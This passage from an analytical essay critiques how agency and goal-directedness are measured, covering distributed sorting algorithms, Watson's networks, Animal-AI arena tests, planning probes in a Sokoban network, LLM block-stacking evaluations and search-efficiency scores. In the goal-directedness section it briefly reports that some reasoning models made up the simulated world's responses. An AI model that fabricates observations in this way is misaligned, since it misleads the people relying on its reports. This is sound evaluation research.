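Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of problem-solving in even simpler systems, the algorithms that computer science students learn for sorting numbers. They intended the row of numbers as a model of a growing body, whose cells can also have to put misplaced parts in order. For example, tadpoles with facial features in the wrong places rearrange them as they turn into frogs.

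In a textbook sorting algorithm, a central procedure moves the numbers. Zhang and colleagues also wrote versions in which each number, or element, follows its own rule and all of them act in parallel:

- **Bubble:** an element swaps with its left neighbour if it is the smaller of the two, or with its right neighbour if it is the larger.
- **Insertion:** an element swaps with its left neighbour if it is the smaller of the two, but only once everything to its left is in order.
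- **Selection:** an element aims for the leftmost place and swaps with whatever is there, however far away, if it is the smaller of the two. Otherwise it aims one place further right.

All three sorted rows of 100 numbers. The researchers then "froze" some elements to represent damaged cells. A movable frozen element never starts a swap, but others can swap with it, while an immovable one stays in place. With either kind, the element-by-element versions ended with fewer errors than the textbook versions, so distributing control did make sorting more tolerant of faults.

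The claim about delayed gratification, or backtracking in the terms used here, rests on a score called *Sortedness*. This is the share of elements that are larger than their left neighbour, with the first element always counting as in order. Sometimes Sortedness falls for a while and then rises again. The delayed-gratification index, D, compares the rise with the drop before it:

$$D = \frac{\text{rise} - \text{drop}}{\text{drop}}$$

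A D of 0 means the row regained only what it had lost, and a D of 1 means it gained twice what it had lost. One of the paper's figures leaves out the subtraction, which would make every value larger by 1, but the averages make more sense with the formula above.

| Frozen elements | Mean D, bubble | Mean D, insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

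Bubble and insertion sort backtracked more when more elements were broken, while selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even a random walker backtracks, so they rely on the increase to conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack in response to obstacles. However, no element checks whether its moves are working.

### A retreat that depends on the ruler

A row of four numbers is enough to show a problem with this. The bubble rule sorts 2, 4, 1, 3 in three swaps when none of the numbers is frozen.

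| Row | Sortedness | Pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 3/4 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 2/4 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/4 | 0 |

Sortedness drops by a quarter and then rises by a half, so D is 1 even though there is no barrier. But the last column counts every pair in which the larger number comes first, whether or not the two are neighbours, and that count falls with every swap. Swapping 4 and 1 was also the only move the rule allowed, so there was no better move to pass up.

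The same is true of longer rows. Swapping two neighbours that are out of order corrects that pair and leaves every other pair as it was, so each swap lowers the count by exactly one. Frozen elements can prevent swaps, but they can't make a swap raise the count. A random row of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, and on average half of them, 2,475, are out of order. This is close to the average number of swaps in the study, which was 2,449 for bubble sort and 2,483 for insertion sort. Selection sort can swap numbers that aren't neighbours, but it always moves the smaller one to the left of the larger one, which also lowers the count, so by this measure none of these algorithms ever backtracks.

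Zhang and colleagues are partly right, though. A system that tried to raise Sortedness at every step would get stuck at 2, 4, 1, 3, because each of the three possible swaps between neighbours lowers Sortedness to 2/4. The bubble rule escapes because it is greedy about a different quantity, just as a greedy agent can get out of the cup-shaped trap by using the labels on C's map. The inventor of bubble sort had already found a measure without traps, so the elements can be sorted without delayed gratification.

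### Do the sorters get past frozen elements?

Under the bubble rule, elements swap only with their neighbours, so nothing can get past an immovable frozen element, and each side sorts separately. This usually leaves two breaks in the order, one on either side of the frozen element. The left break is missing only if the frozen element is larger than everything to its left, and the right break only if it is smaller than everything to its right. Averaged over every position in a row of 100, this gives 1.90 breaks, and Zhang and colleagues found 1.91. For two and three frozen elements, the same reasoning gives 3.67 and 5.35, and they found 3.72 and 5.37. The bubble sorters therefore did about as well as possible when nothing can get past a frozen element.

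Selection sort left about one break per immovable element (1.0, 1.96 and 2.91 breaks for one, two and three elements), as one would expect if only the frozen elements were out of place. Its elements can get past immovable ones because they can swap at a distance. Selection sort's D showed no clear trend, while D rose for bubble sort, whose elements never get past immovable ones. Movable frozen elements are hardly obstacles, since their neighbours can push them along. Bubble sort made no errors with one of them in the row.

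The rise in D therefore needs another explanation. It is also small, since the bubble sorters already scored 0.24 with nothing in their way. Shorter rows may have a higher D. An immovable element in effect cuts a row in two, so three of them turn a row of 100 into four rows of about 24. Sorting rows of 24 with nothing frozen would test this. If D were just as high, the trend would have nothing to do with obstacles.

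Published criticism has focused on another result. When Zhang and colleagues mixed elements that followed different rules, elements with the same rule tended to cluster during the sort, although they had no information about which rule their neighbours followed. With bubble and selection elements, the share of neighbours of the same kind rose from 0.5 to a peak of 0.72, then fell back to 0.5. In a control in which both labels stood for the same rule, the peak was 0.65. Zhang and colleagues think differences in speed may explain the effect, since selection elements reach their places in fewer swaps and so arrive together.

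Hall (2026) disputed Levin's claims about these algorithms in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, an episode of his podcast. In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a forum post that draws on the episode, vladiim argues that once each element acts by itself, one is studying a model with many interacting agents instead of the original algorithm. Researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns in such models.

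This is a fair objection to calling the clustering a hidden ability of bubble sort. It doesn't affect the claim about delayed gratification, because the textbook versions also have a positive D. The two versions of insertion sort differed by only 0.03, and the textbook version of selection sort scored 2.77 higher than the other. But D is highest for a central procedure that just keeps fetching the smallest number left, which is another reason to distrust D.

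### Watson's test for a whole and its parts

Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, also bases his account of agency on temporary setbacks, but tries to avoid an arbitrary measure of progress. He asks whether a system is more of an agent than its parts, rather than whether it is an agent at all, and uses the parts' own goals as the standard. If those goals conflict, some parts will be *frustrated*. The whole is more of an agent than its parts if its organisation lets it accept more frustration for a while and end up with less frustration than if each part had followed its own immediate incentive.

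Random jolts can also knock a system out of a trap, so Watson requires the system's organisation to contain information about which way to go. A ball with momentum barely meets this requirement. Its momentum is a trace of the slope it has come down and may carry it over a small bump into a deeper hollow, but the ball loses that trace as soon as it changes direction. At the other extreme, a system can make a long climb because it has information about what lies beyond.

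For example, six people might choose between two cafés. They form two trios of friends, and each person also has one friend in the other trio. One at a time, in random order, they go wherever most of their friends are. If each trio ends up in a different café, nobody moves, because everyone has two friends present and one missing. Three friendships are then frustrated, meaning that the two friends are in different cafés. The group can reach zero frustrated friendships only if someone first makes a move that increases the number. The first person to cross over would leave two friends to join one, raising the number to four. A second person from her trio crossing would bring it back to three, and the third would bring it to zero.

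Watson's networks can learn to make such moves. Each consists of units that can be in one of two states, with connections that favour either matching or opposite states. A unit changes state if that satisfies more of its connections, with stronger ones counting for more. Eventually the network comes to rest, often with some connections still unsatisfied. While it is at rest, connections between units in the same state slowly shift towards favouring a match, and those between units in opposite states shift towards favouring a difference. This happens without any feedback about which resting states are good. From time to time, a shock scrambles the units' states but not the connections.

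It learns anyway, because good resting states tend to be easier to reach when each constraint involves only two units. In the café example, the six friends end up together from 27 of every 32 starting positions and split by trio from the other five. Suppose that each evening makes people slightly fonder of those in the same café and slightly less fond of those in the other. Members of the same trio always end up together, whereas members of different trios are together on 27 evenings in 32 and apart on five, so at first fondness between trios grows 22/32, or 69 per cent, as fast as fondness within them.

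When the trios are split, each person has two people to stay for and three to cross over for. The new fondness pulls with a strength of 2 towards staying and about 2.06 (3 × 0.69) towards crossing. After enough evenings, this difference outweighs the original friendships. One person crosses over, and the rest of the trio follows. The number of original friendships that are frustrated goes from three to four and then to zero. Watson reports the same pattern in his networks. After learning, their frustration sometimes rises for a long stretch before they reach a better state than they could before learning. They can also find good states that they have never visited.

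This kind of learning favours common resting states, even when they aren't good ones. If the friends had usually ended up split by trio, the same process would have made that split harder to escape. Watson claims only a tendency, which depends on good resting states also being easy to reach.

Here too, the verdict depends on how one defines the parts and their goals, as Watson accepts. If each number's goal in the row 2, 4, 1, 3 is to be larger than its left neighbour, one number is frustrated at first and two after the first swap, so the row counts as accepting short-term frustration. If each number's goal is to have every smaller number on its left, the total frustration falls at every step. Watson's measure also can't compare the planner C with B, because it compares a whole with its own parts. He gives up an absolute scale to answer questions such as whether an organism is more of an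 agent than its cells.

### Learning in simulated gene networks

Genes form similar networks, since the product of one gene can switch others on or off. Watson describes simulations in which such networks evolve under changing conditions. The networks can come to produce several of the body forms that selection favoured in the past, and also new forms with the same regularities, which can speed up later evolution. This learning happens over generations, as natural selection changes the connections.

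Conditioning in a gene network would have to happen within one cell's lifetime, perhaps without any change to the connections between genes. Zhang and colleagues cite simulations by Biswas and others as evidence that models of gene networks have unexpected abilities to learn. In an invented example, two genes are enough for conditioning. A drug switches on a response gene, R. A harmless signal can switch on R only when a memory gene, M, is on, and at first M is off. When the drug and the signal are present together, they switch on M, whose product then keeps M on. After that, the signal can switch on R without the drug.

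| Given to the cell, in order | Memory gene M | Response gene R |
|---|---|---|
| Signal alone | Off | Off |
| Drug alone | Off | On |
| Drug and signal together | Switches on | On |
| Signal alone | Stays on | On |

After one pairing of the drug and the signal, the cell responds to the signal as it did to the drug. Giving the two separately, however often, leaves M off, so the network would also pass the control for unrelated stimuli that experiments on single cells need. Unlike Pavlov's dogs, the network never unlearns the connection, even if the signal comes alone a thousand times. Its only memory is whether M is on, so it is a switch like the one that might explain why two-headed flatworms stay two-headed.

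As with the robots and chicks, a model like this shows that a cell could learn by association without anything resembling a nervous system, but not that any real cell does. To show that one does, an experimenter would have to find a gene that plays the same role as M in a trained amoeba, switch it off and see whether the amoeba stops responding to the signal but still responds to the drug.

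## Tests of detours, patience and planning in AI systems

The builders of a trained neural network can read every number in it, but there may be millions of them, and nobody can tell from reading them how the network will respond to a wall in its path. In this respect the network is more like an animal than one of Braitenberg's vehicles, and some researchers test it as they would an animal. They have the advantage that they can reset the network, repeat a test exactly and change part of the network while it is running.

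### A laboratory for artificial agents

Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional arena in which researchers rebuild experiments from animal psychology. The arena is 40 units square, and the agent is a ball one unit across that sees only what is in front of it (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023, *The Animal-AI Environment*). At each step it can move forwards or backwards, turn by six degrees, do both at once or do nothing. The agent gains points for touching green and yellow balls, which act as rewards like food for an animal, and loses points for touching red ones. Touching a green ball also ends the test. Researchers can add ramps, tunnels and walls, some of them transparent, and can turn off the lights to test whether an agent keeps going when it can't see.

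The score falls slightly with every step, to imitate the hunger that makes a laboratory animal hurry. Over a test of 500 steps, the agent loses one point in total, so waiting for 100 steps loses it 0.2. Some balls "ripen", or gain value over time. If a ball ripened from 1 point to 1.5 over those 100 steps, the agent should wait for it, but if it ripened only to 1.1, the agent should take it at once. An agent that got both cases right would be doing more than moving slowly.

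The standard set has 900 tests in ten levels. The first level only requires collecting food in an open field. The second includes delayed rewards, the third has detours and versions of the cylinder task, and the tenth requires tools. In a 2019 competition, programmers trained agents without seeing the tests in advance.

### Agents and children on the same tests

Voudouris and colleagues (2022) used 40 of the tests to compare 52 children, aged six to ten, with 30 AI agents from the competition. The children earned 61 per cent of the available points on average, and the agents earned 34 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly on the two easiest levels. The gap was widest on the level with fixed obstacles, where a randomly chosen agent would outscore a randomly chosen child only about 3 per cent of the time.

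The two best agents, "ironbar" and "Trrrrr", had almost the same total score but succeeded at different tests.

| Test | ironbar | Trrrrr | Average child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for two yellow balls before taking the green one | Succeeded | Did poorly | Did poorly |
| Wait for a delayed reward, with the lights going out at intervals | Failed | Succeeded | Did poorly |
| Go round a transparent barrier | Did worse than the children | Did worse than the children | Did better than both agents |
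| Get round a transparent Y-shaped barrier | Did poorly | Did well | Did well |
| Start outside a Y-shaped fence, with the food inside | Did poorly | Did well | Did well |
| Start inside a Y-shaped fence, with the food at its point | Did poorly | Did poorly | Came close to the pass mark |

Ironbar seemed patient in the first test of waiting, but the second test reversed the result. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that neither agent has a general ability to delay gratification, and that each passed one test because of some detail of the layout. For instance, an agent that preferred yellow balls would pass the first test without resisting any temptation. This makes Ironbar's results even weaker evidence that waiting and making detours are separate abilities.

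At the transparent barrier, both agents ran into the block and kept pushing forwards, much as the greedy agent B would. With the fence, Trrrrr failed only when it started inside, which is also what one would expect if walking away from food is hard. Dogs show the opposite pattern with a V-shaped fence. But the agents had never met fences in training, and one test of each kind isn't enough to tell whether the difficulty was retreating or the unfamiliar shape.

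The children's scores also need careful interpretation. They played at home on a keyboard, with twice as much time as the agents, and their scores varied with their experience of video games. On average they did poorly at hooking a reward out of a danger zone, although infants can solve similar string-pulling problems with real objects at around 42 weeks old. A child or an AI system can therefore fail in the arena because of the game rather than because they lack the ability being tested.

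### A world model and a hand-written rule

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues also trained Dreamer-v3, a program that learns to predict the results of its actions and practises on its own predictions. They gave it 25 million steps of training, which included one version of every test in the set. Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th out of 64 in the competition, and a hand-written rule that involved no learning would have come 27th.

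On four levels, Dreamer-v3 did better than an agent that moved at random, but it did not do so on the level with fixed obstacles. The theorem about world models implies that a successful agent has a model, but not that an agent with a model will succeed, and Dreamer-v3 had a model and often failed. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or a better order of lessons might have helped.

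The hand-written rule did well on the level in which the lights go out. The designers meant that level to test whether an agent follows a broader plan or just reacts to each image. If a fixed rule can do well on it, a high score is poor evidence of planning.

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tests to three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model attempted every test three times. The models passed some tests on the first two levels and very few after that. The children did clearly better overall. When the researchers added a worked example to the instructions, GPT-4o's score on the obstacle level rose to the lower end of the children's range. But each model had only 12 attempts per level, so one more success raised its score by about eight percentage points.

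The models steered by writing short commands, such as "turn 90 degrees" or "go forwards ten units", and saw one new image after each set of commands. A model that turned right round could therefore swing past the food without seeing it. Each test allowed only 30 sets of commands, and models often lined up almost correctly, missed the food and then ran short. The results therefore reflect clumsy steering as well as reasoning about obstacles, and the models are now more than two years old. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz recommend methods from animal research to guard against both overstating and understating what AI systems can do. One such method would be to measure how often a model reaches food at the same distance with nothing in the way, and to count only the additional failures when there is an obstacle as evidence of poor detour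 skills.

### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A greedy player that always pushes towards the nearest target can make the puzzle unsolvable. Random wandering would eventually get B out of the cup, but it can't undo such a mistake in Sokoban, so thinking before moving matters more here than in an ordinary maze.

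In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by rewarding it for solving puzzles. They gave it no search procedure or model of the rules, so its training was model-free, like that of the rat storing only the values of actions. Each time it received the board, the network passed its internal state through the same layers several times before moving. It learned from comparatively little data and could solve puzzles with more boxes than those it trained on. It also solved 4.7 per cent more puzzles when the researchers showed it the opening position ten times before its first move.

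The last result is the most informative, because a player like D, which looks up its moves in a table, would gain nothing from looking up the same entry ten times. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports the effect of six extra steps of computation in more detail. The network newly solved 6.9 per cent of levels, failed 2.2 per cent that it had solved before, and found better solutions to another 19 per cent. But the extra steps could help for other reasons, such as giving the network more time to process the board, so researchers examined its internal workings.

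In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from a weighted sum of a network's activity. They trained the probes to predict, for each square of the board, which way the player would later step onto it and which way a box would later leave it. If such a probe succeeds before the first move, the network's activity carries information about future moves.

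A probe can succeed even if the network has no plan, because many Sokoban moves are easy to predict from the board alone, and the probe might be doing just that. Even if the network has the information, it may not use it, just as starlings can know two delays and still choose the longer. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, and added to the network the activity pattern that their probe associated with a plan to take the long route. The network then tended to take that route. This shows that the representation helps to cause the moves. Such evidence is still missing for the sequences in which place cells fire while a rat pauses at a junction.

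One probe in the 2024 work predicted the direction of every future push, and using it to change the network's activity affected behaviour more than using any other probe did. Its predictions describe only part of a plan, because they leave out the order of the boxes and the player's route between them. Other probes predicted the player's direction and the next box with high accuracy.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism. The network has separate channels for the four directions, and high activity at a square in the "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Suppose a box stands in a corridor with its target four squares to the right. The network marks "right" at the box, and the mark spreads one square at a time towards the target, while another trail grows back from the target to meet it. If a trail runs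 into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few moves, so the network can replace a bad route before it has pushed any boxes.

This counts as planning. The connections that extend a trail encode how each push changes a box's position, so they form part of a world model that nobody programmed in. But the model covers only pushing boxes on a grid, and training doesn't guarantee that the network will use it well. In one level, the network kept putting one box on a target, taking it off again and putting another box on the same target. It seems to have had a workable plan for each box separately but not for both together.

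Language models are much larger, and researchers have only begun to look for such plans in them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of what the agent's activity encodes about its surroundings and which actions it encodes several steps ahead. This combination can help show whether an agent fails because its internal map is wrong or because it chooses badly. Suppose the food is on the right and the agent goes left. If the probe shows that the agent's map places the food on the left, the agent chose sensibly from a wrong map. If the map is correct, the fault is in how the agent chooses.

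### Having an ability and using it

An animal that takes food from the open end of an opaque tube but then bumps into the wall of a clear one has an ability it fails to use. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to language models. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow.

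The tests consist of four main tasks in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres tall. The model writes an action, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another, and reads what happened.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, after measuring them with an unreliable ruler | Estimating a block's height |
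| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height between two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose such a division and build it, despite random errors and distractions | The same three, and building a specified pair of towers |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

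In the third and fourth tasks, each action has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the simulated world has a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. These tasks therefore test persistence as well as planning.

The score is

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where each R is an average result. R_actual is what the model achieved, R_random is what random choices would achieve, and R_able is what the model would achieve if it used its measured abilities in full. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that it made full use of what it can do. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task that it does badly. This separates the score from maximum entropy goal-directedness and other measures that don't correct for ability.

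To estimate R_able for the first task, Everitt and colleagues took the errors a model made when its only task was to measure a block. They added these errors to the true heights, picked the two blocks that then seemed tallest, and repeated this 10,000 times. Suppose there are four blocks, and two picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, while the best two make one of 17. If the simulated towers averaged 16.8 centimetres and the model's own towers averaged 16.2, its score would be (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

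Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times at each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, with Gemini 1.5 Pro close behind, but the top two still seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on the information-gathering and combined tasks. Several models reached 1 on cognitive effort. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when they had to both plan and build, so their scores were lower.

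Most of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. This can lead to mistakes, because a single reading has a typical error of 10 per cent. If each block is measured once, a block of 8 centimetres will seem taller than one of 9 about one time in five. Averaging nine readings of each block reduces that to less than one time in a hundred. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it took only one reading of each and built a poor pair of towers.

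To check whether the length of the conversation caused the models' trouble with larger tasks, Everitt and colleagues led the three Gemini models through the separate steps within one long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when left to handle the whole task on their own. Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not bring it close to its full ability.

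A model could score 1 on this measure while making little effort. If it measured each block only once in both the height test and the tower task, R_able would be low, and its performance in the tower task could match it. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks call for less goal-directedness than large ones, and as a separate check they counted measurements in the height test. Ranking the models by this count gave nearly the same order as the main score. In a further test, a tower of 15 blocks fell down partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models' willingness to rebuild matched their main scores, except among the Gemini models, which made up three of the eight.

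A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the model may be pursuing a different goal. Developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be doing what its training rewarded. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal saving energy. They also had to exclude the models of the time that reasoned at length before answering, because those models often made up the simulated world's responses. The ranking therefore reflects early 2025, and current models would need to be tested separately.

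### How long a task an AI agent can finish

Tests that use blocks or arenas help isolate one ability, but most measurements of current AI agents use real work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, helped make task length a standard measure with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long a task takes people when an AI system completes it half the time. This was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

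A gain of this kind doesn't show which ability improved. Suppose a three-hour task has 20 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that succeeds 25 per cent of the time makes an uncorrected mistake on about 6.7 per cent of steps. To succeed half the time, as METR's measure requires, it has to reduce that to about 3.4 per cent. It could do so by making fewer mistakes, which is skill, or by repairing about half of the mistakes it makes now, which is persistence. Better memory would also help if the mistakes came from forgetting earlier results, and better planning would help if they came from choosing a route that could never work.

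Task length is measured by how long a person takes, which may not reflect how hard the task is for an AI agent. A three-hour task might have a hundred easy steps or one hard one, and these may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Success rates in everyday work would also be hard to interpret, because people choose which tasks to give agents. If people assign more ambitious work as agents improve, the rates would understate the improvement, and if they learn to pick tasks that suit the agents, the rates would overstate it.

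An experimenter could test some of these abilities separately by borrowing from the tests of animals and blocks. Deleting an agent's notes halfway through a task would test its memory, and spoiling one of its finished steps would show whether it notices and repairs the damage. To test for detours, the experimenter could make the obvious method fail after an hour's work, so that the agent has to undo part of what it has done. An agent that kept patching the failed method would be in B's position, even if it could finish long tasks when nothing went wrong.

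### Graded scales for AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI agents on four scales: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They adapted the autonomy scale from the levels for self-driving cars, and it begins with systems that can act only as a person dictates. They profile the Go program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools and Waymo's self-driving car to help people decide how much oversight a system needs.

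For that purpose, it makes sense to separate autonomy from competence. B is autonomous because nobody directs its steps, yet a short wall stops it. An autonomous but incompetent agent may need more supervision than a competent one that waits for approval, and a single scale of agency would hide this difference.

Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists five dimensions of "agenticness": interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. It places navigation under interaction with the environment, so a reader who sees getting round a wall as a sign of goal-directedness would find the evidence there rather than under goal-directed behaviour.

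In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults on ten faculties. They would rate what a system accomplishes, including with its built-in tools, regardless of how it works. One faculty, executive functions, includes planning, inhibition and cognitive flexibility. If these abilities are separable in machines, as they seem to be in parrots, a single score for that faculty could be the same for a system that plans well but can't hold back and one that holds back well but can't plan.

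Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system tends to do from what it can do. Under their scheme, a model could match most people on all ten faculties and still measure each block only once.

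## Measures based on how efficiently a goal is reached

Everitt and colleagues scored a language model against what its measured abilities would allow. Nobody can test an amoeba's abilities one by one like that, but one can compare an amoeba with blind luck. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, do this with a score they call *search efficiency*:

$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

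Here τ_blind is the average amount of some resource that a random walk uses to reach the goal, and τ_agent is the average amount the system itself uses. The resource may be time, energy or anything else that adds up over the moves. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that uses a thousandth as much as the random walk scores 3. Unlike the cognitive light cone, K therefore measures competence.

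Both costs must refer to the same problem space. Chis-Ciure and Levin give it five parts: states, moves (each with a cost), constraints that rule out impossible moves, an evaluation that ranks the states, and a horizon (how many steps ahead the system looks).

A random walker that starts at the closed end of a corridor, with food ten squares away at the other end, needs 100 steps on average to reach it, the square of the distance. The greedy agent B needs ten, so its K is 1. In a corridor of 1,000 squares its K is 3, although it follows the same rule and is no more skilful. K therefore rises with the length of the corridor, even though Chis-Ciure and Levin hold that comparing the agent with a random walk corrects for the difficulty of the task. In the cup-shaped trap B never reaches the food, so its number of steps counts as infinite and its K is minus infinity.

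### An amoeba and a flatworm

The first of their two worked cases is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which follows a chemical gradient to food 100 micrometres, or ten cell lengths, away. They estimate that random motion would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to reach the food, based on measurements of how fast unguided amoebae spread out. They estimate that the amoeba takes about 100 seconds. The midpoint of the random-motion range gives K = log₁₀(17,500/100), or about 2.2.

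The figure of 100 seconds looks too short. Chis-Ciure and Levin also state that the amoeba moves by pushing out bulges about 3 micrometres long, roughly one every 15 seconds. Even if each bulge carried the cell forward by its full length, the trip would take 500 seconds, and K would be about 1.5.

The estimate for random motion matters more. It is roughly the time a wandering cell takes to get 100 micrometres from its start in any direction, but food lies in one particular place. Suppose the food is a patch 20 micrometres across in the middle of a round dish, and the amoeba starts 100 micrometres from the centre. A random walk takes about 23 days on average to find the patch if the dish is 2 millimetres across, which makes K 4.3, and about six years if the dish is 2 centimetres across, which makes K 6.3. The amoeba makes the same 100-second trip in both dishes. Chis-Ciure and Levin checked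 a different version of their formula, which lowers K to about 1.9, and concluded that the order of magnitude is often robust to such choices, but the size of the dish changes K far more.

In their other case, Chis-Ciure and Levin treat the flatworms' growth of barium-tolerant heads as a search through combinations of genes. About 2,700 transcripts differed in the tolerant worms. They suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of these, which gives 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. A worm fragment has about 100,000 stem cells, and each could try one new combination per 30-hour division cycle. Trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms needed 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

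Nobody has measured how many genes the worms need to change. The table keeps the other figures and varies only that number.

| Genes required | Combinations | Time for blind search | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 3 | 3.3 billion | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 million | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2,700 | 30 hours | −1.5 |

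With two genes the worm does barely better than chance, and with one it does worse. Such small numbers of genes are plausible, since blocking just one kind of channel was enough to save the original heads.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate very conservative, partly because they drew the ten genes from the 2,700 transcripts that responded rather than from all 138,026 known sequences. Drawing from all the known sequences would raise K to about 38. But the later study of individual worms found differences in only 132 genes, and drawing the ten from those lowers K to about 8.

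The blind search is also unusually handicapped because getting nine of the ten changes right helps it no more than getting none right. Suppose each change helped a little by itself. The 100,000 cells could then try all 2,700 single changes in one cycle, keep the best, and add another in the next cycle. Ten cycles take 12.5 days, a third of the time the worms took. A simple greedy search would therefore be faster than the worms and have an even higher K. A built-in response to overexcited cells would also score 21 if it took 37 days, even though it involves no search.

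Chis-Ciure and Levin also estimate a horizon of one 0.3-second step for the amoeba and about 22,000 one-second steps for the flatworm. They describe the difference as a large gain in predictive depth. But the flatworm's figure is the roughly six hours that its stem cells spend in one phase of the cell cycle, counted in seconds. The same method would give a horizon of 240 steps to a kettle that takes four minutes to boil, so a long horizon is not in itself evidence of prediction. Chis-Ciure and Levin use neither horizon to calculate K.

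### Comparing one species with another

Chis-Ciure and Levin want to place amoebae, flatworms and the vertebrate cortex on the same scale, based on how much more efficiently each reaches its goal than a random walker would. By their figures, the flatworm's advantage is 19 orders of magnitude larger than the amoeba's. This gap mostly reflects the size of the space being searched, since the amoeba is compared with random movement around a dish and the flatworm with a random search through lists of genes, which is a much larger space. The amoeba would also get an enormous score if its trip were described as a search through all possible sequences of bulges.

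They acknowledge this problem, writing that K is only as good as the null model and that an unfairly handicapped random walk makes a system look more intelligent than it is. They therefore require the random walker to face the same constraints and costs as the system. In their example of a patch of cortex with 10,000 neurons and a million synapses, the random walk might run through connection strengths, firing rates or whole spike sequences, and each choice would change K. They think the merit of K is that people using it must state such choices openly.

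Stating the assumption openly is a merit, but the assumption can still be wrong by 20 orders of magnitude. K is more trustworthy if experimenters measure the baseline, as Reid and colleagues in effect did with their slime-covered dishes. K can also safely compare systems that share a problem space. If one strain of amoeba takes 100 seconds and another takes 200 in the same dish, their scores differ by 0.3 however long the random walk takes, because that time cancels out. But comparing the two times directly would work just as well.

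Chis-Ciure and Levin also hope to add up K across the stages of a process to locate the intelligence in an organism. This works only if the ratios for the stages multiply. When an amoeba makes two identical trips in a row, both its time and the random walker's double, so K stays at 2.2, whereas adding the K values of the two trips would give 4.4.

### Persistence and plasticity from observed paths

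Lee and McShea need no imagined search, because they work from recorded paths. Their measure of persistence is

$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R}$$

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. In open space R is usually one half, so a system that makes 70 of 100 moves towards its goal has a persistence of 0.4. Near a wall, R depends on which moves the wall leaves open.

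To measure plasticity, they plot each path's length against its starting distance from the goal and fit a line. Plasticity is 1 divided by the line's slope. If starting one centimetre further away adds two centimetres to the path, plasticity is 0.5.

They tried both measures on *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a gradient of attractant. The recordings gave about 265,000 moves of half a second each, and about 52% went up the gradient. Persistence was around 0.04 along most of the channel. Plasticity was 0.71 for one arbitrary finishing line and 0.50 for another further up.

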